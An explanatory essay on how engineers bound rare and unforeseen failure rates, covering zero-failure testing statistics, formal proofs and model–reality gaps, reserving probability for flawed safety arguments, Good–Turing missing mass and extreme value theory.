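# Formal models, structural priors and unknown failure modes

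## What are unknown unknowns, and why does testing miss rare failures?

Safety engineers have two broad ways to find out how often a machine or program will fail. They can run it many times and count the failures, or they can describe it mathematically and work out what the description permits. Counting works well for common failures, but it is very slow for failures that happen once in a million hours and useless for failures that the test conditions cannot produce. A mathematical description can cover situations that nobody has tried, but the results apply to the real system only if the description fits that system.

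A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can fail, with its own cause. A *known risk* is a failure mode whose rate engineers can estimate from past failures, such as hardware wearing out. A *known unknown* is a failure mode that somebody has listed but whose rate nobody has measured. For example, a driverless taxi company can list snow as a hazard, but if it operates only in cities without snow, it has no data on its crash rate in snow. An *unknown unknown* is a failure mode that nobody has listed, so no analysis assigns it a probability.

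People can name an unknown unknown only after they have discovered it, so examples have to come from the past. In life-critical software, for example, designers guarded against bugs by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson then ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, credit such experiments with exposing "a formerly unnoticed critical assumption", which made shared errors a known unknown.

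### The rule of three

If a system passes n trials without a failure, dividing failures by trials gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to rely on the system. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites this objection from the literature on reliability engineering, where zero failures are common. It makes more sense to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making n passes in a row surprising.

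Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves this by taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So:

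p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which has long been popular in medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces it to papers by Louis (1981) and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. The approximation is good even for modest numbers of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule gives a bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%.

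The bound has 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would all pass less than one time in twenty. Other confidence levels change only the numerator, to about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Testing is enough for failures as frequent as 5% or 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify programs that have learned by trial and error, says that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes without a failure. The same calculation applies to *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without giving one, and AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

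The rule also has the advantage that nobody needs to know what the failures are. Unlike a list of hazards, the figure 3/n bounds the rate of all failures together, including failure modes that nobody has listed, as long as they would occur as often in the trials as in use. But the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the target rate.

### What rare failures cost to rule out

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked at systems such as aircraft controls, for which the usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, an engineer who wants to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one unit or 34 years with 10,000 running side by side. Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter (10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour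 mission) and calculated that testers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one failure with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

They also examined a shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs, then extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimate also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

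Other specialists in software reliability reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most demanding class of safety software, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

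The safety target for self-driving cars is less strict, because they are compared with human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Their formula, C = 1 − Rⁿ, is the equation above in different letters, with C for the confidence level and R for the probability of getting through one mile without a failure. It gives a minimum of 275 million miles, all without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, or showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate, would take billions of miles.

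| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

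*Miles of driving needed, as Kalra and Paddock calculate them. The years assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.*

A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the shortest of the distances for deaths. It had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Counting crashes has therefore worked for injuries, but Waymo makes no statistical claim about deaths alone because it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference.

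### When more trials add nothing

So far the obstacle has been time and money. A different problem arises when the failure cannot occur under the conditions of the test.

Suppose that a car will make a share w of its trips in snow, and that all the test trips are dry. Its overall failure rate is:

(1 − w) × (rate on dry roads) + w × (rate in snow)

A run of n dry trips without a failure puts the failure rate on dry trips below 3/n, but the rate on snowy trips could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best bound on the overall failure rate is therefore (1 − w) × 3/n + w, where w is the share of trips that are snowy. As n grows, this bound shrinks toward w but never below it. If 1% of trips are snowy, a million dry trips without a failure and a billion support practically the same claim, that at most about 1% of all trips will end in failure. People's confidence that a car won't fail on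 every snowy trip comes from what they know about cars and snow, not from the trials. An unknown unknown is worse, since the engineer doesn't know which condition is missing from the trials or how large w is.

Martyn Thomas (2016) pointed out in a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, that the mileage figures hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Waymo's driverless record covers only some of those conditions. Its cities get no appreciable snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. Results also differ between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysis *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covered about 50 million driverless miles, found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco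 and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

The system, as well as its surroundings, must stay the same. Developers improve their cars during a test programme that lasts years, and Kalra and Paddock warn that this can raise the number of miles needed, because the early miles tested a different version of the car. Waymo pools data across software releases, arguing that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service so far, but the pooled data are much weaker evidence about next month's release.

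Independence is also easy to lose. Ten thousand runs of one scenario count as far fewer than ten thousand independent trials of a car. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds the same problem in the zero or near-zero results that AI developers publish. One OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. Neither the number of runs nor the number of tasks can be used as n in the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials gives no bound.

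Finally, testers can miss failures that occur during a test. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must judge every output right or wrong, which often takes longer than producing the output. If they catch only a share d of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n), so catching half of them doubles the bound. For a failure mode that leaves no trace in the log, d is zero, and a clean record is no evidence that the failure is rare.

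### Proving instead of counting

Some engineers took this arithmetic as a reason to change method. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from a human rate of one death per million hours of driving and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take around 30 billion miles, which the paper cites as the reason for "the need for a formal model".

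A *formal model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings from which one can derive properties. Consider a robot arm that works beside people and must never move its hand faster than 1 metre per second. That requirement, written out formally, is the *specification*. An engineer could test the arm for 3,000 shifts and, if nothing went wrong, claim that it breaks the limit in at most one shift in a thousand. Or the engineer could model it as follows:

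- The controller reads the hand's speed every 10 milliseconds, with an error of at most 0.02 metres per second.
- The motors can add at most 0.05 metres per second between two readings.
- When a reading reaches 0.9, the brake acts at once, and the speed stops rising until a reading is below 0.9 again.

The arm starts at rest. Whenever a reading is below 0.9 metres per second, the true speed is below 0.92, and it is still below 0.97 by the next reading. Then either the new reading is below 0.9 and the same argument applies, or the brake acts. So the hand never reaches 1 metre per second in any movement, however long the arm runs. The proof required no trials, and it covers movements that no tester would think of.

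Let R be everything the real arm can do, M everything the model allows and S everything that respects the speed limit. The engineer proves that M lies inside S and assumes that R lies inside M. If both are true, R lies inside S. This is a *model-based guarantee*, which means that if the model's assumptions hold, the system meets its requirement in every case or with a stated probability. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, combines proof and testing in this way. A proof rules out collisions in every situation that a model of the physics contains, and tests supply evidence that the model behaves as expected. The model has parameters for reaction time and minimum braking, so the proof does not cover a car that brakes more weakly than that minimum on ice.

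The cap on the arm's acceleration is a *structural prior*, an assumption about the form of the world or a system that lets a few observations support conclusions about many unobserved cases. Because motors have limited force, a cap based on bench measurements also holds for movements that nobody has measured. Setting the cap higher than the motors can reach also helps. If the real motors can add only 0.04 metres per second between readings, a model with a higher cap allows everything the arm can do and some things it can't. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, so anything true of all its movements is also true of the arm's. But if the cap is too high, the arm works more slowly than it needs to. With a cap of 0.2, for example, the brake would have to act at 0.78.

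Now suppose that the speed sensor slips on its shaft and reads half the true speed. The hand can reach 1.8 metres per second before the brake acts. The proof contains no mistake, but R no longer lies inside M. This is a *model–reality gap*, a difference between the model and the thing it describes that can make the guarantee false in practice. A test programme that logged speeds from the same sensor would miss the problem too.

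Requiring proofs also restricts what engineers can build. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) chose techniques that engineers can characterise completely with mathematics instead of more powerful algorithms that they can only simulate and test. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that verifying a system is tractable only if its designers planned for verification.

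The voting programs show how much a structural prior can lower an estimated failure rate, and how far off the estimate may be if the prior is wrong. Suppose that three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the chance that the voted system fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware, because engineers can put components in separate cases with separate power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and no physical law keeps two teams from making the same mistake.

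Even a long test might not reveal the error. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions fail independently, the system should fail about three times in ten billion hours. If shared errors actually occur once in ten million hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often as calculated, but a 100-year test would still have roughly a 92% chance of finding no shared error.

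Model-based guarantees can therefore establish failure rates too low for any test programme to demonstrate, but they rely on assumptions that tests may be unable to confirm. One can reserve some probability for a flaw in the argument itself, or try a middle course such as extreme value theory, which extrapolates from observed extremes to worse ones. But the models that should have ruled out the slipped sensor and the shared programming error did not include them. This leaves open whether formal methods remove unknown unknowns or only move them into the claim that R lies inside M, and, if they only move them, whether that is still worth doing.

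## How much probability should be kept for what a model leaves out?

The proof about the robot arm rules out any speed of 1 metre per second or more, but the sensor can slip, so the probability of a breach is not zero. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include the possibility of a slip in the estimate.

Let X be the failure and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A calculation based on the argument gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. Anyone deciding whether to use the arm needs P(X):

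P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For the arm, P(X | A) is zero, so all of the risk is in the second term. The same is nearly true of any argument that ends in a very small number. Suppose that a model gives a disaster a probability of 10⁻⁹, that one in a thousand arguments of this quality is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the disaster has a probability of one in a hundred. Then:

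P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total is ten thousand times the model's figure. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Refining the model until it gave 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only 0.01%.

The correction matters only when the model's figure is tiny. If that figure were 10%, the total would still be almost exactly 10%. Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate figures, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. But when the figure is 10⁻⁹, almost any alternative is higher.

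They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining risk, so arguments are not hopeless even though P(not A) can never reach zero. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total in the example falls to about 10⁻⁸. This works only if the flaws are independent, unlike the errors in the voting programs.

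### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. When astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the *theory* might be Newtonian mechanics. The *model* applies it to this asteroid, with measured positions and a decision about which other planets to include. The *calculation* turns the model into a number. Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then:

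P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is not exactly true, but it is adequate for describing the motion of many asteroids. It is not adequate for describing the electrons in an atom.

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Some mistakes appear only in extreme conditions. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

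Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, so more careful arithmetic would not have corrected the prediction. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

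Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. Omitting it today would be a modelling error, but Kelvin could not have listed it among the things his model left out.

Such cases show that serious experts make these errors, but not how often. Ord and colleagues estimate a rate from retractions of scientific papers. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals do not retract every flawed paper, so the retraction rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. But errors may be rarer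 in physics than in biomedicine, and a safety report on a dangerous machine probably gets more checking than an ordinary paper. A figure of 10⁻³ for P(not A) is therefore defensible but rough. Engineers who pair a verified program with a tested one face a similar problem when they estimate the probability that the verified one is perfect.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to two particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

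That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was supposed to establish. The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets rarely get destroyed. Their corrected argument gave a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, even lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) needs its own estimate.

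The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised fears that it would create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano responded in 2008 with a series of fallback arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

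The physicists published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody could be that sure they had made no mistake, so the number has almost no bearing on P(X).

Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable level of risk and calculated how low P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it.

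P(X | not A) is easier to estimate for ordinary machines. It is roughly the probability that an engineer would give to the failure without the argument. If similar robot arms without a proof break the speed limit once in a hundred shifts, then 1 in 100 per shift is a reasonable value. There is no such record for the first machine of its kind.

### Estimating unseen probability from what appeared once

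Statisticians have a method for estimating the probability of things that nobody has observed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working to break the German Enigma cipher. It estimates the *missing mass*, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines as the total probability of the kinds of thing that do not appear in a sample. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a version that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations.

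Suppose a warehouse logs 100 robot stoppages. Wheel slips caused 41, blocked sensors 32, lost network connections 17 and flat batteries 6. A torn label, a bird, a jammed door and spilled oil caused one each. The *Good–Turing estimate* is 4/100, so about 4% of future stoppages should have a cause not yet in the log.

To see why this works, take each entry out of the log in turn and ask whether its cause appears anywhere else. For 96 entries it does. The other four would have been surprises, and the next stoppage is about as likely to be a surprise as any of these. In algebra, a cause with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all causes and dividing by n gives:

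Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the expected probability of the causes that would still be unseen after n − 1 observations, which is close to the figure for n. The sum includes causes that nobody has thought of, so the method accounts for unknown unknowns without requiring a list of them.

The estimate is not very precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error, for the worst-case distribution, is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. This is a typical error of about 8 percentage points with 100 observations and 0.8 with 10,000. If a system has always passed its tests, no outcome appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, so the engineer has to return to the rule of three.

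The method also assumes that logged and future stoppages come from the same distribution. In the sum above, p is both the chance that a cause enters the log and the chance that it will strike later. If a cause has probability p in the test warehouse but q in the place where the robots will work, the engineer needs Σ q × (1 − p)ⁿ, which the entries seen once do not estimate. Suppose the robots move to a cold store where frost causes 5% of stoppages. Like snow on the dry test trips, frost had no chance of entering the log, so it adds 5 percentage points to the true missing mass without changing the estimate.

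The estimate also depends on how the person sorting the log decides what counts as a separate cause. If that person recorded each object that blocked a sensor as its own cause, many more causes would appear only once and the estimate would rise. The 4% also doesn't measure harm, because the next new cause could be as minor as a bird or as serious as a fire.

Even so, the approach is useful where the conditions of use can be sampled. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to machine learning by counting situations that appear too rarely in the data to support reliable predictions, as well as those that never appear. Engineers can use the result to decide when a system should abstain. But P(not A) for a single safety argument is harder to estimate this way, because nobody has a large sample of arguments from the same source.

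### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they tried to say how strongly evidence supports a theory. *Bayesians* give each theory a *prior* probability and revise it when evidence arrives. If T₁ to Tₖ are the possible theories and E is the evidence, Bayes's theorem gives:

P(T₁ | E) = P(T₁) × P(E | T₁) ÷ [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁) + … + P(Tₖ) × P(E | Tₖ)]

The sum in the denominator has to include every possible theory. The statistician G. A. Barnard objected in a 1962 exchange, excerpted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

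In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed completing the list of hypotheses with a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above", and leaving it without a numerical prior. John Earman later described how it would work with one. A new theory would get its probability from the catch-all, and the older theories would keep theirs. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because less probability would be left for each later theory.

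Besides a prior for the catch-all, Bayes's theorem requires P(E | catch-all), the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls this "utterly intractable", because working it out would require predicting the future of science. P(X | not A) in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, presents the same problem, because "not A" covers every way the argument could be wrong, including ways nobody has imagined.

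Salmon's solution was to compare theories with one another. The denominator is the same for T₁ and T₂, so dividing one equation by the other removes it, and the catch-all goes with it:

P(T₁ | E) ÷ P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] ÷ [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The ratio of two theories' probabilities is enough to choose between them, and an accident investigator can use it to decide which of two suspected causes to check first. It is less useful for safety. A ratio of nine to one is compatible with probabilities of 90% and 10%, but also with 0.9% and 0.1%, and in the second case the real cause is almost certainly something else.

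### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that in fundamental science the truth has usually lain outside the theories scientists were considering. Scientists often reason by elimination, rejecting every theory but one and accepting the survivor. This works only if they have thought of all the serious candidates. Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century biology, as Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin, for instance, thought that the features of parents directly produce those of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both. Stanford finds similar gaps in the work of Galton and Weismann, and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

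*What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes this as a combination of two older arguments. One is that the evidence may fit several theories equally well. The other, the *pessimistic induction*, is that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so present ones may be false too.

The argument also applies to safety engineering, where analysts often list the hazards, deal with each one and conclude that the system is safe. Forber and Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford's examples mostly concern individuals. Other scientists soon found what Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed, and today's scientific community is far larger. Stanford answers that the space of serious theories seems to have no clear boundary, so even a large community with plenty of time may not exhaust it.

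Ruhmkorff thinks that the historical record cannot support this answer. Even if people are bad at thinking of alternative theories, it does not follow that there is always another one to find. Stanford's examples are also a biased sample, because they are all theories that scientists later replaced, so something was always missing from them. This bias is a serious problem for anyone trying to estimate a probability. Accident reports have the same bias, since they describe the safety arguments that failed and omit the ones that held. The retraction rate that Ord and colleagues use is crude, but its denominator at least includes all published papers.

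Another reply is that replaced theories often contained parts that survived. Stanford objects that this helps only if scientists can say in advance which parts of today's theories will last. Engineers are in a stronger position than physicists because they only need theories that are accurate enough for the job. Future physics is unlikely to change predictions of how fast a motor can accelerate a robot arm, for example. Stanford's argument therefore supports a large reserve of probability most strongly when a theory is new or when engineers apply it far outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

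### Growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have more recently asked how people should change their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had not considered. Karni and Vierø (2013) developed a rule, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*, that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. For example, an engineer might think there is a 60% chance that a fault is in the sensor and a 40% chance that it is in the software. If a colleague then suggests a loose coupling and the engineer gives it 10%, the rule lowers the other two probabilities to 54% and 36%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

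The rule would also allow 50% for the coupling, and 30% and 20% for the others. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) treats this freedom as a key limitation and adds an assumption to narrow the choice. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when new consequences are discovered, the model also allows arbitrary reversals in a person's preferences among the available actions.

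In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement, because a new idea can change what old evidence supports. Learning of special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in older hypotheses about the speed of light. In the engineer's case, a loose coupling might explain the strange readings that had pointed to the sensor, so the sensor should lose more probability than the software.

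The work above deals with what to do after a surprise. In the 2013 model, people act as if their current list were complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome x, which means "none of the above". In its example, a person chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect. Only four of the nine possible combinations can be fully described. The model gives x a utility, which is low for people who fear the unknown and high for people who find it exciting.

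It also allows a discovery to increase a person's sense of ignorance. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth left less to explore, but the discovery of atoms opened up new questions. A discovery can also raise a Good–Turing estimate. If the next stoppage in the warehouse has a fifth one-off cause, the estimated missing mass rises from 4% to about 5%.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that contains every possibility not on the list, because that would require grasping the complete set of possibilities. They instead use a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for whatever a person suspects is missing from the list. In one of their examples, a policymaker considers a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The policymaker might favour the plan under every outcome on the list and still reject it because of what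 might be missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan is worth +10 if the list is complete and −300 if something unforeseen happens. Reserving a 5% probability for the unforeseen gives the plan an expected value of −5.5, while reserving 2% gives +3.8. The expected value becomes negative when the reserved probability exceeds about 3.2%.

They also propose a consistency test, *Awareness Reflection*. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives sun and cloud 40% each and keeps 20% in reserve for some other weather. If they expect to give the other weather 30% on average after finding out what it might be, and expect no other change, the reserve should already be 30%. Someone who breaks this rule can end up accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. The test can reveal that someone doesn't really believe in their reserve, but a person who consistently keeps 2% passes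 just as one who keeps 20% does.

### Is any reserved figure arbitrary?

None of these methods produces a single correct value for the reserve, so a critic can fairly call any figure arbitrary. But an analyst who reports the model's 10⁻⁹ without a reserve has in effect set the reserve to zero, the one value nobody defends. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, adds that risk managers usually have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and a choice is unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

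Ord and colleagues argue that keeping a reserve for the unknown would not prohibit everything. Even dropping a pencil might have some unimagined catastrophic effect, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

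The objection is strongest in close cases. In the example of cooling the planet, the choice between 2% and 5% decides the matter, and no calculation can settle it. Many engineering decisions are less sensitive:

| Reserve, P(X \| not A) × P(not A) | Total if the model gives 10⁻⁶ | Total if the model gives 10⁻⁹ | Total if the model gives 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
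| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The largest reserve in the table is ten thousand times the smallest, but people who hold either can agree that improving the model's figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² is a waste of money. It would be better spent on an independent second argument, or on checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller and more common failures, which Ord and colleagues also recommend.

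## What must be assumed to extrapolate from observed failures to worse ones?

Besides using small failures to check a model, engineers can measure how bad each one was and estimate from the measurements how often much worse ones will happen. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop at a painted line 20 centimetres before a walkway for people. In 5,000 logged stops, the robot overran the line 50 times, never by more than 4 centimetres. By the rule of three, we can conclude from this log only that the robot reaches the walkway in fewer than about 6 stops in 10,000. But that calculation ignores the sizes of the overruns, and anyone who looks at them will suspect that an overrun of 20 centimetres is much rarer.

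*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics used to quantify such a suspicion. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record, and AI researchers have begun to extrapolate the failures of language models in a similar way. It is a weak structural prior, because the engineer assumes that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape but assumes nothing about brakes, floors or anything else that might cause an overrun.

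### Two theorems about tails

The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem* is about the largest value in a large sample. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent observations from one distribution, and let Mₙ be the largest of them. Mₙ tends to grow with n, so statisticians subtract a number bₙ and divide by a positive number aₙ to keep the result in a fixed range. If some choice of aₙ and bₙ makes its distribution settle down to a limit other than a single fixed value, then that limit, apart from its location and scale, has the form:

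P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ y) → exp[−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)]

The original distribution could have almost any form, but the limit depends on it only through one number, the *shape parameter* ξ (xi).

The *Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem* uses every observation above a high threshold u, not only the largest. It applies to the same distributions, with the same ξ. For a suitable scale σ(u), as u rises toward the upper end of the distribution:

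P(X − u > σ(u) × y | X > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)

The right-hand side is the tail of the *generalised Pareto distribution*. When ξ is zero, both formulas take their limiting forms, and the tail becomes e^(−y). In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the result's condition, and they compare the result to the central limit theorem, its counterpart for averages.

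In practice, engineers choose a threshold and treat the limit as exact above it. If a share ζ of all cases exceeds u, then for any higher level x:

P(X > x) ≈ ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

They get ζ by counting, and they estimate σ and ξ from the sizes of the exceedances.

For the robot, ξ determines how the average remaining distance changes as an overrun gets longer. Suppose the threshold is the painted line and σ is 1 centimetre. If ξ is zero, a robot that has overrun by any distance will travel another 1 centimetre on average. If ξ is 0.2, the average remaining distance grows from 1.25 centimetres at the line to 3.75 centimetres when the robot is 10 centimetres past it. Such a tail is *heavy* and has no upper limit. If ξ is −0.2, the average remaining distance shrinks as the overrun grows and reaches zero at 5 centimetres, which no overrun can exceed.

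### Three tails that look alike in a small sample

| ξ | Half of overruns exceed | One overrun in 10 exceeds | One stop in ten million exceeds | Chance per stop of passing 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.65 cm | 1.8 cm | 4.5 cm | 0 |
| 0 | 0.69 cm | 2.3 cm | 11.5 cm | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.2 | 0.74 cm | 2.9 cm | 45 cm | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

*Threshold 0, scale 1 centimetre, and one stop in 100 past the line.*

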